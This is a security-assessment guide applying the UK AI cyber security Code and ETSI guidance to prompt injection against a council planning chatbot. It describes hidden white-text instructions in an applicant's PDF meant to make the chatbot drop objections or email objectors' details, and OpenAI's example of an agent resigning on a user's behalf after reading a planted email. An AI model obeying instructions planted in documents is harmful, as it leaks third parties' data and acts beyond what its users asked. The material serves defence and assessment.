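### Passing on a threat that the Developer cannot resolve

Provision 3.2 fits prompt injection better than any other because it covers threats that Developers can't resolve. When Developers identify such a threat, it shall be communicated to System Operators so that they can include it in their own threat modelling. System Operators shall then pass the information to End-users. The communication should describe the risks and potential impacts in detail and recommend actions to address or monitor the threat.

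The duty covers only threats that someone has identified, so a Developer whose threat model omits prompt injection has nothing to disclose. This is another reason to treat the omission as a failure under 3.1. A Developer might also claim that a filter has resolved the threat. An assessor should not accept this claim, given David C's conclusion that no product can fully remove the risk.

In the planning example, information about the risk comes first from the model company. ETSI's guide suggests that model companies include known risks and mitigations in their public documentation. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* does this for prompt injection, warning developers that untrusted text can contain malicious attempts to override instructions and naming the theft of private data as a possible aim. But the council, as the Developer of its own configuration, has to add that objectors' details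 in particular are at risk.

For applications that summarise documents, ETSI recommends telling operators about indirect prompt injection so that they can introduce mitigations such as "PDF checks and reviews". This is slightly at odds with the Low rating for summarising internal documents, although a low risk can still need disclosing. The suggested mitigation is also weak. An officer who reviews the applicant's PDF on screen will not see white text on a white page, so the review would have to cover the text that the software extracts. Even a careful check can miss an instruction, and it does not limit what the chatbot can do when that happens.

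Objectors are not in this chain, because 3.2 covers only System Operators and End-users, and objectors are at most affected entities. The closest provision for them is 10.3 (5.3.1-3), which recommends, but does not require, that Developers and System Operators support affected entities during and after an incident. An objector might therefore learn about the risk only after their details had leaked, if at all.

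### How OpenAI's disclosures compare with 3.2

OpenAI's warnings about Atlas are a useful test of what provision 3.2 requires. In agent mode, Atlas can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. For public users, OpenAI is both the Developer and, in effect, the System Operator. Around the time of the launch, its security chief called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", as Willison noted. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 22 December 2025 in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*.

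The post covers each of the elements in 3.2:

- **Risk:** Attackers can plant instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. OpenAI considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully "solved".
- **Impacts:** The agent could forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent came across the email and resigned on their behalf.
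- **Recommended actions:** Users should stay logged out of websites when the task allows it, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions instead of asking the agent to take "whatever action is needed".

The post comfortably meets the "shall" in 3.2 if publication is enough, and it meets most of the "should". But it doesn't give the rate at which attacks still succeed, or any advice on recognising an attack that has already worked, which a user would need to monitor the threat. OpenAI has since published a figure. Cross reports that in October 2026 the company gave its GPT-6 Sol model a score of 97.13% for defence against indirect injection, compared with 99.99% for direct injection.

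The purpose in 3.2 is that End-users "are made aware", but many people who use a browser never read the maker's security blog. One assessor could accept a public post as sufficient, while another could ask for evidence that the warning reached users.

OpenAI came closer to the stricter standard in February 2026, when it added "Elevated Risk" labels to features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), the labels explain what a feature does, what changes when a user turns it on, what risks it may add and when it is appropriate to use. Users see the label while deciding whether to use the feature. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that it has reduced the risk enough for general use. That is reasonable for a warning label, but an organisation following 3.2 would have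 to keep telling users about any threat it still could not resolve.

At the same time, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which lets an organisation's administrators disable tools that an attacker could use to extract data. For example, it limits browsing to cached pages. This gives System Operators a control they can apply as well as a warning. A company that deploys such a product to its staff becomes a System Operator, and should not assume that those staff have learned of the remaining risk from the vendor's blog.

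### A disclosure notice for planning officers

Under 10.2.1 (5.3.1-2.1), System Operators shall give guidance on appropriate use that highlights the system's limitations and potential failure modes. ETSI's example for a chatbot is a warning that it can struggle with complex or ambiguous questions. Following a hidden instruction is surely a failure mode too, and this duty applies whether or not a Developer has reported an unresolved threat. The council could satisfy both 3.2 and 10.2.1 with one notice, shown to officers when they open the chatbot:

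> The planning assistant reads documents written by applicants and the public. Someone could hide instructions in a document, and the assistant might follow them without telling you. Those instructions could make it leave objections out of a summary, give you false information or try to send personal details outside the council. We have reduced this risk, but neither we nor the company that supplies the model can remove it. Read the original documents before you make a recommendation. If the assistant asks you to approve an email, check the recipient and the contents, and refuse if you did not ask for the email. If the assistant does anything else you did not ask for, or a summary does not match the file, stop using it on that case and call the IT security desk. Keep the document, because we will need to examine it.

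The last paragraph covers monitoring as well as prevention. An assessor could ask a few officers what they would do with an unexpected approval request. Their answers would be better evidence of awareness than a copy of the notice.

Residents who consult the chatbot are also End-users, and one of them may be the applicant with the hostile PDF. A full account of the council's checks would help that person evade them. Since provision 3.2 only recommends detail, the council can warn residents that documents may manipulate the chatbot's answers and advise them to check anything important with an officer, without explaining how its defences work.

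### Reviewing the remaining risk and planning for failure

Under provision 3.4 (5.1.3-4), Developers and System Operators should continuously monitor and review their infrastructure according to their risk appetite. It also states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. No other provision acknowledges residual risk as directly, but this one creates no duty to record or reduce that risk in either the Code or ETSI's European Standard.

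In the guide's example, an organisation learns that attackers have begun using emoticons to get past safety measures, and builds its own guardrails to detect and block them. Watching for new techniques is worthwhile, though attackers can get around such filters by rewording. OpenAI took continuous review further by training a model to search for injections that work against Atlas. It found a new class of them and released an updated agent trained to resist it. A council can't do this, but it can record when its model provider releases such an update and review its own threat model in response.

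Provision 11.1.1 is stronger. It requires Developers to have contingency plans and other ways of reducing security risks, "particularly in instances where updates cannot be provided". ETSI's examples concern old software that an organisation can't update because of compatibility problems. With prompt injection, companies can and do release updates, but none of them closes the flaw. The duty still applies, because "particularly" means that it isn't limited to systems without updates. A Developer therefore can't avoid it by arguing that updates are available.

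ETSI suggests rate limiting and enhanced logging for an outdated chatbot. Neither would stop the planning attack, which needs only one email. A useful plan would let the council switch off email, PDF uploads and database queries separately, name someone authorised to do so at any hour, and explain how officers would handle applications in the meantime. An assessor can test the plan by asking the council to turn off email and timing how long it takes.

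The council would then have to tell its users, because 10.2.2 (5.3.1-2.2) requires System Operators to proactively inform End-users of security-relevant updates. ETSI gives an example close to the planning case, in which an organisation tells staff that it has disabled a chatbot's email function after attackers abused it through prompt injection.

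## Checking and cleaning what the model reads

A planning chatbot is much less useful if the council switches off PDF uploads after an attack. While uploads are on, the council can try to catch hostile text before the model reads it. Provision 5.4.1 (5.2.1-4.1) requires System Operators, Developers and Data Custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model". How much each must do depends on which data and inputs they can access and where these are located. They shall repeat the checks and sanitisation when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (further training on data that the system collects in operation).

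### The wording of provision 5.4.1

Most disagreements will probably concern "when designing the model", but the other phrases also affect what a council has to do.

- **"Checks and sanitisation"**: No glossary defines a check. The definition of sanitisation describes a process for removing malicious content, but it ends with "ensuring data integrity and security", which sounds like a guaranteed result. Nobody can guarantee that result for free text, so an assessor who took the definition literally would fail every chatbot that reads documents. It seems more sensible to treat sanitisation as work that an organisation must do, and to judge how well it does it.
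- **"Based on their access"**: The model company receives the text of the applicant's PDF as part of a longer prompt and never sees the page. The council's software has the file itself, so only the council, or a supplier that runs the chatbot for it, can find out that some of the type is white.
- **"Where those data and inputs are stored"**: This supports checking the case database as well as the upload form. The database may hold years of letters that arrived before anyone at the council had heard of prompt injection.
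- **"Repeated when model revisions are made"**: Read literally, only revisions that respond to user feedback or continuous learning count. If the model company replaced its model with a cheaper one, the council would have no duty under 5.4.1 to repeat its checks, though 11.2 (5.4.1-2) recommends new security tests after major updates.

ETSI added a sentence that refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause doesn't mention open source.

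### Whether the duty covers inputs in operation

On a narrow reading, 5.4.1 applies only while an organisation is designing or training a model. The provision uses the phrase "when designing the model", and it would not need to require repetition if the duty applied all the time. It also comes under secure development, between a provision that gives "training or test data" as its example and one on training data and model weights. A council that buys access to a finished model does not design one, so on the strictest version of this reading it would have no duty under 5.4.1.

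Earlier documents give this reading some support. The secure operation part of the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* has a separate principle on sanitising inputs to a model "in use", a phrase DSIT did not adopt. The May 2024 draft Code in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* had almost the same wording for 5.4.1. The draft covered anomalous inputs elsewhere, in a note on monitoring that suggested tools for detecting them.

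On a broad reading, the duty also covers files and messages that arrive while the system is running. The provision mentions "inputs" as well as "data", and the glossaries use "input" for what someone gives a working model, as in the definition of a prompt. The provision also binds System Operators, and many of them deploy models they had no part in designing, so they could never perform the duty on the narrow reading.

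The guides clearly support the broad reading. For this provision, ETSI's guide recommends sanitising and validating all data, "both training datasets and runtime inputs", and its chatbot example is sanitising user prompts to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Sotiropoulos's guide gives the same advice. Officials reviewed that guide before publication, so it is good evidence of what DSIT intended, though it can't add a requirement.

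"When designing" is probably best read as setting when an organisation must plan and build its checks, which then run on whatever input arrives. This reading gives System Operators something to do and fits the guides, although it stretches "the model" to mean the whole system. An assessor who applies it should say so in the report, because a supplier could reasonably object. It is safer to rely on 2.2 (5.1.2-2) as well, which requires systems to withstand "unexpected inputs" and has no wording that could limit the duty to training.

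### Attacks through an API

An API is an interface that lets one program use another. The council's software, for example, sends each prompt to the model company through the company's API. Under 6.2 (5.2.2-2), a Developer that offers an API to external customers or collaborators shall apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. The provision's only example is a limit on how fast customers can send requests, which makes it harder to reverse engineer a model or poison it quickly.

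The duty is wide enough to include prompt injection, since the applicant's hidden instruction reaches the model through an API. The example given, a rate limit, would not stop the planning attack, which needs only one PDF and one request from an officer using the council's own account. A rate limit would help a little if the attacker could also use the chatbot, because it would slow down their testing of different wordings.

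ETSI's guide goes further than the provision, suggesting that chatbot developers flag repeated API calls with unusual input patterns and that model companies use a second language model, moderation tools or anomaly detection to spot suspicious queries. These measures are also aimed mainly at attackers who send many requests. For rate limits, the guide proposes "X requests per minute per user" without giving a value for X.

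An assessor should therefore ask a model company which of its API controls examine the content of a request. The council has duties under 6.2 only if it offers an API of its own, for instance to architects' software that submits applications.

### What "input validation" can do with a PDF

Input validation is ETSI's main recommendation against prompt injection. The guide suggests training chatbot engineers to use validation to "mitigate" the attack, and building it into the design to "prevent" it. The guide also recommends validation and sanitisation when a developer changes a chatbot's feedback options, and updating the validation after an incident. However, "prevent" overstates what validation can do, and the guide never explains what validating free text involves.

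In ordinary software, validation means comparing an input with a rule. A planning reference number has a fixed pattern, so the software can reject anything else. A supporting statement can contain almost any sentence, which leaves much weaker checks. For the applicant's PDF, they might run in this order:

1. **File type and size.** The software confirms that the file really is a PDF and rejects one that is too large. This helps against malware and overload. It does nothing about the hidden instruction, which is a sentence or two in a valid file.
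2. **Hidden text and markup.** The software removes text that a reader could not see on the page, along with comments, metadata and formatting code. Alternatively, it turns each page into an image and reads the text from that, so that the model and the officer see roughly the same thing. Either method should remove the white type. Neither would remove the same instruction in black type on page 14.
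3. **Source labels.** The software marks the extracted text as coming from an applicant before adding it to the prompt. The model may then give the text less weight as an instruction, but the label is only more text in the prompt. It is more useful to the surrounding software, which can apply stricter rules whenever a prompt contains an outsider's words.
4. **Classification.** A classifier, usually a smaller model, gives the text a score for how much it resembles an injection. If the score reaches a threshold, the software blocks the document or sends it to a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks and produces more false alarms.

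The second step is cheap and well worth having. Applicants have little legitimate reason to put white type on a white page, so the software can also alert an officer when it finds some. (Scanned documents often carry an invisible layer of searchable text, so it should compare that layer with the page before raising an alarm.)

The council should run these checks when the model is about to read a document, not only at upload. Upload checks alone would miss old letters in the case database and emails that staff file there by hand.

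### Why cleaning a document differs from protecting a database

With SQL injection, a developer doesn't need to recognise an attack at all. Suppose the council's website lets residents look up an application by its reference number. A badly written site would build the query by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM applications WHERE ref = '" + input + "'"`

The database receives a single string and parses it to separate commands from values. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the value early, so the database treats what follows as SQL.

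A parameterised query leaves a gap instead:

`SELECT * FROM applications WHERE ref = ?`

The database parses this query first, which fixes its structure, and then puts the visitor's input in place of the question mark. Because the parsing is already finished, the input cannot change that structure, even if it is a page of SQL.

Formally, the database computes run(parse(query), value), so the value never enters the parsing step. The chatbot has no separate parsing step and draws its output from P(output | s, q, d), where s is the system prompt, q is the officer's question and d is the document.

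The remaining option is to remove the dangerous parts of d, which works when an attack differs in form from legitimate content. The NCSC gives the example of an image that an attacker has altered very slightly to fool an object detector. JPEG compression can sometimes defeat this attack because it blurs the changes but leaves the picture recognisable. A prompt injection works through the meaning of the text, which the chatbot needs to write a summary. If the software removed everything that could influence the output, every application would get the same summary.

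The software also cannot simply delete sentences that look like instructions, because planning files contain many of them. An applicant who submits revised plans may well ask the council to disregard the earlier drawings. If a filter deleted that sentence, the officer could assess the wrong extension. An objector might quote a suspicious instruction to report it. Whether such a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it, for whom and why.

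Some tasks allow stricter validation. If an officer needs only the height of an extension, a model with no access to email or the database could read the PDF and return a number, and the software could reject any other output. This is about as close as a chatbot gets to a parameterised query. The applicant could still make the model return the wrong height, but couldn't use its output to instruct the rest of the system to send an email.

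### How well detection filters perform

*When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) shows how much the performance of these filters varies. It tests detectors on whole datasets that were kept out of their training, an approach called leave-one-dataset-out, because a detector can do well on familiar data by learning the quirks of a dataset instead of the signs of an attack.

ProtectAI's ready-made classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections, though it flagged just 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

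The researchers also tested a general language model as a judge on 10,054 prompts that were either indirect injections or harmless, using four differently worded sets of instructions. The judge detected between 11% and 93% of the injections, depending on the wording. Their own detector, which examines a language model's internal activity instead of the text alone, did better than the judge at the same rate of false alarms.

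To see what such rates would mean in practice, suppose the council's chatbot reads 2,000 documents a month and two contain an injection. The last two columns are only illustrative, because these numbers are invented and planning documents differ from the study's prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | False alarms a month | Attacks caught a month, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
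| ProtectAI | 8% | 4.2% | 84 | 0.2 |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 82.4% | 1,646 | 2.0 |
| Judge, lowest detection | 11% | 1.4% | 28 | 0.2 |
| Judge, highest detection | 93% | 18.9% | 378 | 1.9 |
| Judge, at 3.5% false alarms | 46.0% | 3.5% | 70 | 0.9 |
| Researchers' detector | 68.2% | 3.5% | 70 | 1.4 |

Even with the researchers' detector, only about one flag in 50 would mark a real attack. The share of flags that are correct is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of documents that contain an attack, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. Here that is 0.001 × 0.682 / (0.001 × 0.682 + 0.999 × 0.035), or about 2%. Officers who open about 50 harmless documents for every hostile one may well stop looking carefully.

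The same imbalance makes overall accuracy a poor measure, because a filter that never flagged anything would still classify 99.9% of the council's documents correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts from how well it decides what to block when false alarms must stay rare. A detector can have acceptable overall scores and still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

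*PIDS-Bench* (September 2026) examines a related problem, over-defence, in which a detector flags harmless text because it has features associated with injections. The request to disregard earlier drawings could cause this. The benchmark runs three ready-made classifiers, including ProtectAI's, on the same examples with thresholds fixed in advance. Fixed thresholds matter when comparing products, because a vendor that can choose the threshold after seeing the results can make either its detection rate or its false-alarm rate look good.

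### How far a council should rely on a filter

A filter that catches two-thirds of injections is worth having if it is cheap and the council can cope with the false alarms. It will stop some careless attackers and people who copy known attacks, and a flagged document can give early warning of an attempted attack. ETSI's guide bases its advice for 2.2 on defence in depth, which assumes that some attacks will get through. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, likewise lists prompt injection handling for inputs and outputs alongside other controls, such as rate limits and oversight.

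The objection to filters is that they can leave an organisation less safe by giving its staff false confidence. The detection rates above come from fixed collections of attacks, and someone who adapts an attack to a particular filter will probably get past it more often. The NCSC warns that limits on what people can enter as a prompt cannot eliminate attacks, and that filters may need updating as attackers find ways past them. Provision 5.4.1 sets no required level of performance, so a council could install ProtectAI's classifier, miss most indirect injections and still say that it applies checks to its inputs.

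This objection seems right about how organisations are likely to use filters, but it isn't a reason to go without one. The council should decide what the chatbot may do as if the filter did not exist. If it would require approval before an unfiltered chatbot could email outside addresses, it should still require approval after adding a classifier that misses a third of injections. An assessor can look for this mistake in the threat model, where an entry might rate the likelihood of an attack as Low because "input validation is in place".

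### What evidence an assessor could collect

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| A diagram of every source of text the model reads, with the checks on each | Whether any route, such as old letters in the database, has no check | Whether the checks work |
| The code and settings of the upload software | Whether it removes hidden text, and whether anyone can bypass it | What happens to an instruction in visible type |
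| A trial with a harmless PDF that contains white text | Whether that text reaches the model | Whether other hidden text would |
| The classifier's version and threshold, with results on a sample of the council's own documents | How many false alarms officers face, and how many sample attacks it catches | How it would do against an attack written to get past it |
| A vendor's accuracy figure | How the product did on the vendor's data | Almost anything about planning documents |
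| Records of flagged documents and what staff did about them | Whether anyone investigates the flags | Attacks that the filter missed |
| Dated results from before and after each model revision | Whether the council repeated its checks | Whether the checks were good enough to begin with |

The trial with white text is probably the most useful for the effort. It takes a few minutes, needs no real attack, and gives a clear result if the assessor can see the exact text the software sends to the model. A council that can't produce that text will also struggle to investigate an incident.

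The records of flagged documents are the easiest to misread. A month with no flags could mean that nobody attacked the chatbot, that the threshold is too high or that the filter has stopped working. The assessor can narrow down the cause by asking the council to put a test document that the filter should flag through the live system and show the resulting flag.

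## Recording and protecting system prompts

The council can't control what applicants write in their PDFs, but it writes the chatbot's system prompt itself. Four provisions affect how it must look after that text:

- **2.3 (5.1.2-3):** Developers shall create an audit trail to support data preparation, security audits and incident response. It shall cover the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts incorporated into the system".
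- **5.2 (5.2.1-2):** Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators shall have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets and to manage version control.
- **8.1.1 (5.2.4-1.1):** The design documentation that Developers must keep under 8.1 (5.2.4-1) should include security-relevant information, such as guardrails and potential failure modes.
- **8.3 (5.2.4-3):** Developers should have an audit log of changes to "system prompts or other model configuration". They may share it with System Operators and End-users.

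If a council successfully argued that it was not a Developer, only 5.2 would bind it. Neither DSIT nor ETSI defines an asset, but ETSI's guide counts the system prompt as one, and it would be odd to leave out the text that sets the chatbot's rules.

### Whether a change log is compulsory

Provision 2.3 seems to require the log of system prompt edits that 8.3 only recommends. It calls for a record of a system prompt's lifecycle, which consists mostly of edits, so a record that omitted them would hardly cover the lifecycle. But this reading makes the recommendation in 8.3 almost redundant.

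On a narrower reading, each provision has a separate purpose. Under 2.3, an organisation would have to record which prompts it uses, who is responsible for them and how it approves changes. The log of individual edits would remain a recommendation. A supplier could then conform with a two-page procedure and a copy of the current prompt.

That seems too little, because 5.2 requires version control, which means keeping earlier versions. The purpose of 2.3 also suggests testing whether investigators can tell from the records which prompt was live at the time of an incident. Dated copies of every version would probably satisfy both provisions, but undated drafts would not.

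Even on this stricter reading, a firm could claim to follow the Code while omitting:

- the reason for each edit and the name of whoever approved it;
- changes to settings such as how much randomness the software allows in replies;
- any description of guardrails or failure modes;
- customers' access to the log.

Assessors could disagree about whether an audit trail must name the person who edited the system prompt. Audit trails normally show who did what, but neither the Code nor the April 2025 specification defines the term. If a council buys its chatbot, the supplier could change the prompt without ever showing the council the old or new wording, unless a contract term prevents this.

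### The measures in ETSI's guide

For provision 2.3, ETSI recommends putting a chatbot's system prompt under version control and documenting all changes. For critical systems with compliance requirements, it suggests write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting an entry.

It also recommends logging the search terms and document IDs when software retrieves material for the model. This is the most useful measure for the planning attack, because the log could show that the applicant's PDF was in the prompt when the email went out. The council would also need to keep a copy of the file as the model read it, since an ID is little help if someone has replaced the document.

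The guide's example for 5.2 restricts access to the system prompt by role and allows updates only through an automated release process. ETSI also recommends backing up prompts so an organisation can restore a version it trusts.

The log entries suggested for 8.3 contain a date, a user ID and a description of the change. Administrators should receive an alert when someone modifies a prompt template that contains important guardrails. The guide recommends giving System Operators and Data Custodians access to the log, although the provision mentions System Operators and End-users. The guide's list is better for the council because End-users may include a hostile applicant.

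### What a log reveals

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, bypassing the company's review process and directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised extra checks on employees' prompt edits, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

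A change log is useful in this kind of incident because it can show when the edit happened and which account made it, and it keeps the previous version ready to restore. But someone has to check the log. X users noticed the strange replies that day and shared screenshots, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). An automatic alert of the kind ETSI recommends might have warned xAI's staff before the public saw the replies.

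A log can also miss a change. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, which xAI blamed on an update to an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Californian television station KEYT reported that the update was active for 16 hours and quoted the instructions that xAI held responsible. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of these instructions did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI may have had a fuller internal record, but its public one did not match what the model had received. Willison recommended updating the public record automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. The council's log could also miss a change if its software adds a line to the prompt after loading the logged file.

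The planning attack would not appear even in a perfect change log, because it does not change the system prompt. An assessor should therefore not treat a clean log as evidence that nobody has attacked the chatbot. Investigators could use the log to rule out an unauthorised edit, but to find the email they would need records of what the system did, kept under 12.1 (5.4.2-1).

### Training models to rank instructions

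The council might try to stop the attack by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore instructions in documents. Whether this works depends largely on how the model's developer trained it.

OpenAI has ranked instructions by source since 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the current order as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI uses "system" for its own instructions, so the council's system prompt would count as a developer message. Tool messages contain whatever a program returns, such as a search result or a file.

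When instructions conflict, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Formally, let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of replies that remain acceptable after considering the higher-ranking roles, and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. Then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Taken literally, this rule would stop the planning attack only if a higher-ranking instruction ruled out the email. Otherwise, the model could summarise the application and also email the objectors' details, which would follow both the officer's instructions and those in the PDF. Tool content needs a stricter rule, under which the model does not follow any new instructions it contains.

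Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the hierarchy by giving it tasks with a simple high-ranking rule, such as not revealing a PIN. A second model tried lower-ranking messages until it found one likely to make the first model break the rule. A short program then scored the first model's replies, and training rewarded those that kept the rule. Some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

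The trained model's score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, offering bounties for success and letting them refine each attempt. These adaptive attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. The rate was 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the replies. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the people were attacking the simple training rules and not an agent with access to email. Even so, a perfect score against fixed attacks is poor evidence that a determined person will fail.

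Reliability also varies greatly between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on fixed conflicts between instructions. On average, models upheld the system prompt against a user 84.6% of the time, but upheld the user's task against instructions in tool content only 69.6% of the time. On the tool-content tests, which are the relevant ones for the PDF, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. Models also resisted leaking information (80.3%) more often than they resisted distorting it (66.7%), so an attack may be more likely to produce a misleading summary than to leak a telephone number.

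The wording of the system prompt made a large difference to some models. Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0% of the conflicting instructions with no warning about tool content and 88.9% with a detailed warning. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%. For a model like Grok 4.20, a careless edit to the system prompt could remove most of the system's resistance. This is probably the best reason to treat provision 8.3 as if it were mandatory.

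The council can't retrain a commercial model, but its software assigns a role to each piece of text. If the software pastes the PDF into the officer's message, the applicant's words get the same priority as the officer's. Putting special markers around the PDF is a weaker alternative. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a model may not follow markers it was never trained on.

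### What the provisions leave out

None of the 72 provisions requires organisations to keep secrets out of system prompts. If a developer put the case database's password there, a user might persuade the chatbot to reveal it. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed system-prompt restrictions on disclosure only 82% of the time. An assessor could object under 5.4 (5.2.1-4), the duty to protect sensitive data, though its examples are training and test data. Good record-keeping makes this mistake worse. Version control keeps the password in every old copy of the prompt and write-once storage prevents anyone from deleting it, so the council would have to change the password.

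The provisions also do not prohibit using the system prompt as the security boundary. DSIT defines guardrails as predefined constraints or rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour. Both a system prompt instruction never to email objectors' details and software that blocks such emails fit that definition. A supplier could list both as guardrails under 8.1.1, although only the software would still work if the model followed an injected instruction.

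No provision requires an organisation to separate untrusted content from instructions, whether by assigning roles or by designing the system so that a model that reads such content cannot act on it.

One defence of these omissions is that a baseline standard should leave the method open. An assessor could still reasonably fail a chatbot under 2.2 (5.1.2-2) if only a sentence in its prompt protected objectors' details, but the supplier could answer that the text does not rule out this design.

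### A sample log entry and how to check it

This hypothetical entry records a change to the planning chatbot:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 13 of the system prompt replaces version 12 |
| Live from | 9 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Editor | User ID JK214, digital services |
| Approver | User ID RM087, IT security |
| Text added | "If an officer asks, draft an email to the applicant summarising the objections. Leave out names and contact details." |
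| Text removed | None |
| Reason | Officers were typing these summaries by hand |
| Other configuration | Same model version, tools and permissions |
| Security review | More emails will go to applicants; see the threat-model review of 6 November. The instruction to leave out contact details is not a control. Case queries already omit them, and an officer approves every email. |
| Tests | Results for versions 12 and 13 with hostile documents attached |
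| Hash | A short code calculated from the exact text of version 13 |
| If it goes wrong | Restore version 12 |

The entry has more fields than ETSI suggests. The security review is worth including because 3.1.1 (5.1.3-1.1) requires threat modelling when a configuration change creates a risk. The hash lets an assessor check the wording quickly, since any change to the text would change the hash.

An assessor could then run these checks, using a test copy of the chatbot for any that involve changing something:

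| Check | Problem it could reveal | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the system prompt that the live software sends, and compare its hash with the log | Instructions added outside the logged file | Fails 2.3, because the audit trail omits the prompt in use |
| Pick a past date and ask for the prompt that was live then | Missing versions | Fails 2.3 and probably 5.2 |
| Try to edit the prompt from an ordinary staff account | Weak access control | Fails 5.2 |
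| Try to release an authorised editor's change without approval | A review process that staff can bypass | Arguable under 5.2; no provision requires a second person's approval |
| Try to delete a log entry as an administrator | A history that an insider could rewrite | Departs from ETSI's advice if the system is critical |
| Search all versions for passwords, access keys and personal data | Secrets that a user could extract | Arguable under 5.4 |
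| Delete the sentence about contact details, then request an email that includes them | A guardrail that exists only as wording | Arguable under 2.2 |
| Find the role in which PDF text reaches the model | Applicants' text with an officer's priority | Arguable under 2.2 |

The first and last checks require the exact text the software sends to the model. An assessor who has already captured that text for the white-text trial can run all three checks together.

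## Limiting permissions and requiring human approval

Input checks and system prompts will sometimes fail, and the damage then depends on what the software lets the chatbot do. Provision 2.6 (5.1.2-6) is the main control on this. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, internal or external, Developers and System Operators shall ensure that its permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".

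The reason ETSI's guide gives is that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and "can be coerced by an attacker".

### What provision 2.6 requires

The organisation decides what counts as functionality. A council that described its chatbot as a general assistant for all planning correspondence could justify almost any permission. An assessor should therefore compare the permissions with the business requirements, which the council documented under 2.1 (5.1.2-1) before it had a reason to defend the permissions.

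"Risk assessed" adds little on its own, because 2.6 requires the council to assess the risk of each permission but does not specify what it must do if the risk is high.

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its work needs. Provision 2.6 more or less requires this with the words "only provided as required", and ETSI's guide uses the term in its advice on 2.6. Among the provisions themselves, the term appears only in 6.3 (5.2.2-3), under which Developers shall create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that ensure "separation and principle of least privilege". A supplier could argue that the drafters knew the term and chose a weaker rule for live systems, but the wording of 2.6 and ETSI's guide make that argument not very convincing.

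Under 6.1 (5.2.2-1), Developers and System Operators shall evaluate their access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines. An organisation could meet the literal wording by identifying measures and never applying them. The evaluation is still useful for establishing whose access the chatbot uses. If the chatbot has its own account covering every case, an officer who handles one district can reach all the others through it. If it uses the officer's access, it can reach only what the officer can, but a hidden instruction can exploit that same access. Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as relying on the user's access in this way, and recommends finer-grained permissions to address it.

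Provision 3.1.2 (5.1.3-1.2) requires Developers to manage the risks of models with superfluous functions, such as a model that accepts several types of input in a system that needs one. If the council's model also accepts speech, the council can block that function at the API, as ETSI suggests. The chatbot may need to read images of scanned letters, so that function is harder to give up. The provision covers what the *model* can do, so an unnecessary tool, such as write access to the case database, fits better under 2.6.

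### A permission table for the planning chatbot

For provision 2.6, ETSI recommends considering a list of every integration and its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the integrations could cause the organisation. In the planning attack, most of the harm falls on objectors, so the council should also ask about harm to people outside the organisation.

The table shows the chatbot before the council adds any controls. Suppose officers also use the chatbot to tell objectors when a committee will decide an application.

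| Tool | Scope granted | Does a function need it? | What an injected instruction could do | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uploaded PDFs | Every application | Yes, for the case in hand | Pull in more hostile text from another file | The open case only |
| Read objections | Every case | Yes, for the case in hand | Leave objections out of a summary, or collect them from other cases | The open case, without names |
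| Read objectors' contact details | Every case | Not for summaries; yes for meeting notices | Collect names, addresses and telephone numbers | None; separate software adds addresses to notices |
| Write to the case database | Every case | No | Change or delete an objection | None |
| Send email | Any address | Yes, for notices and replies | Send personal data to the applicant | Drafts only; an officer sends them |

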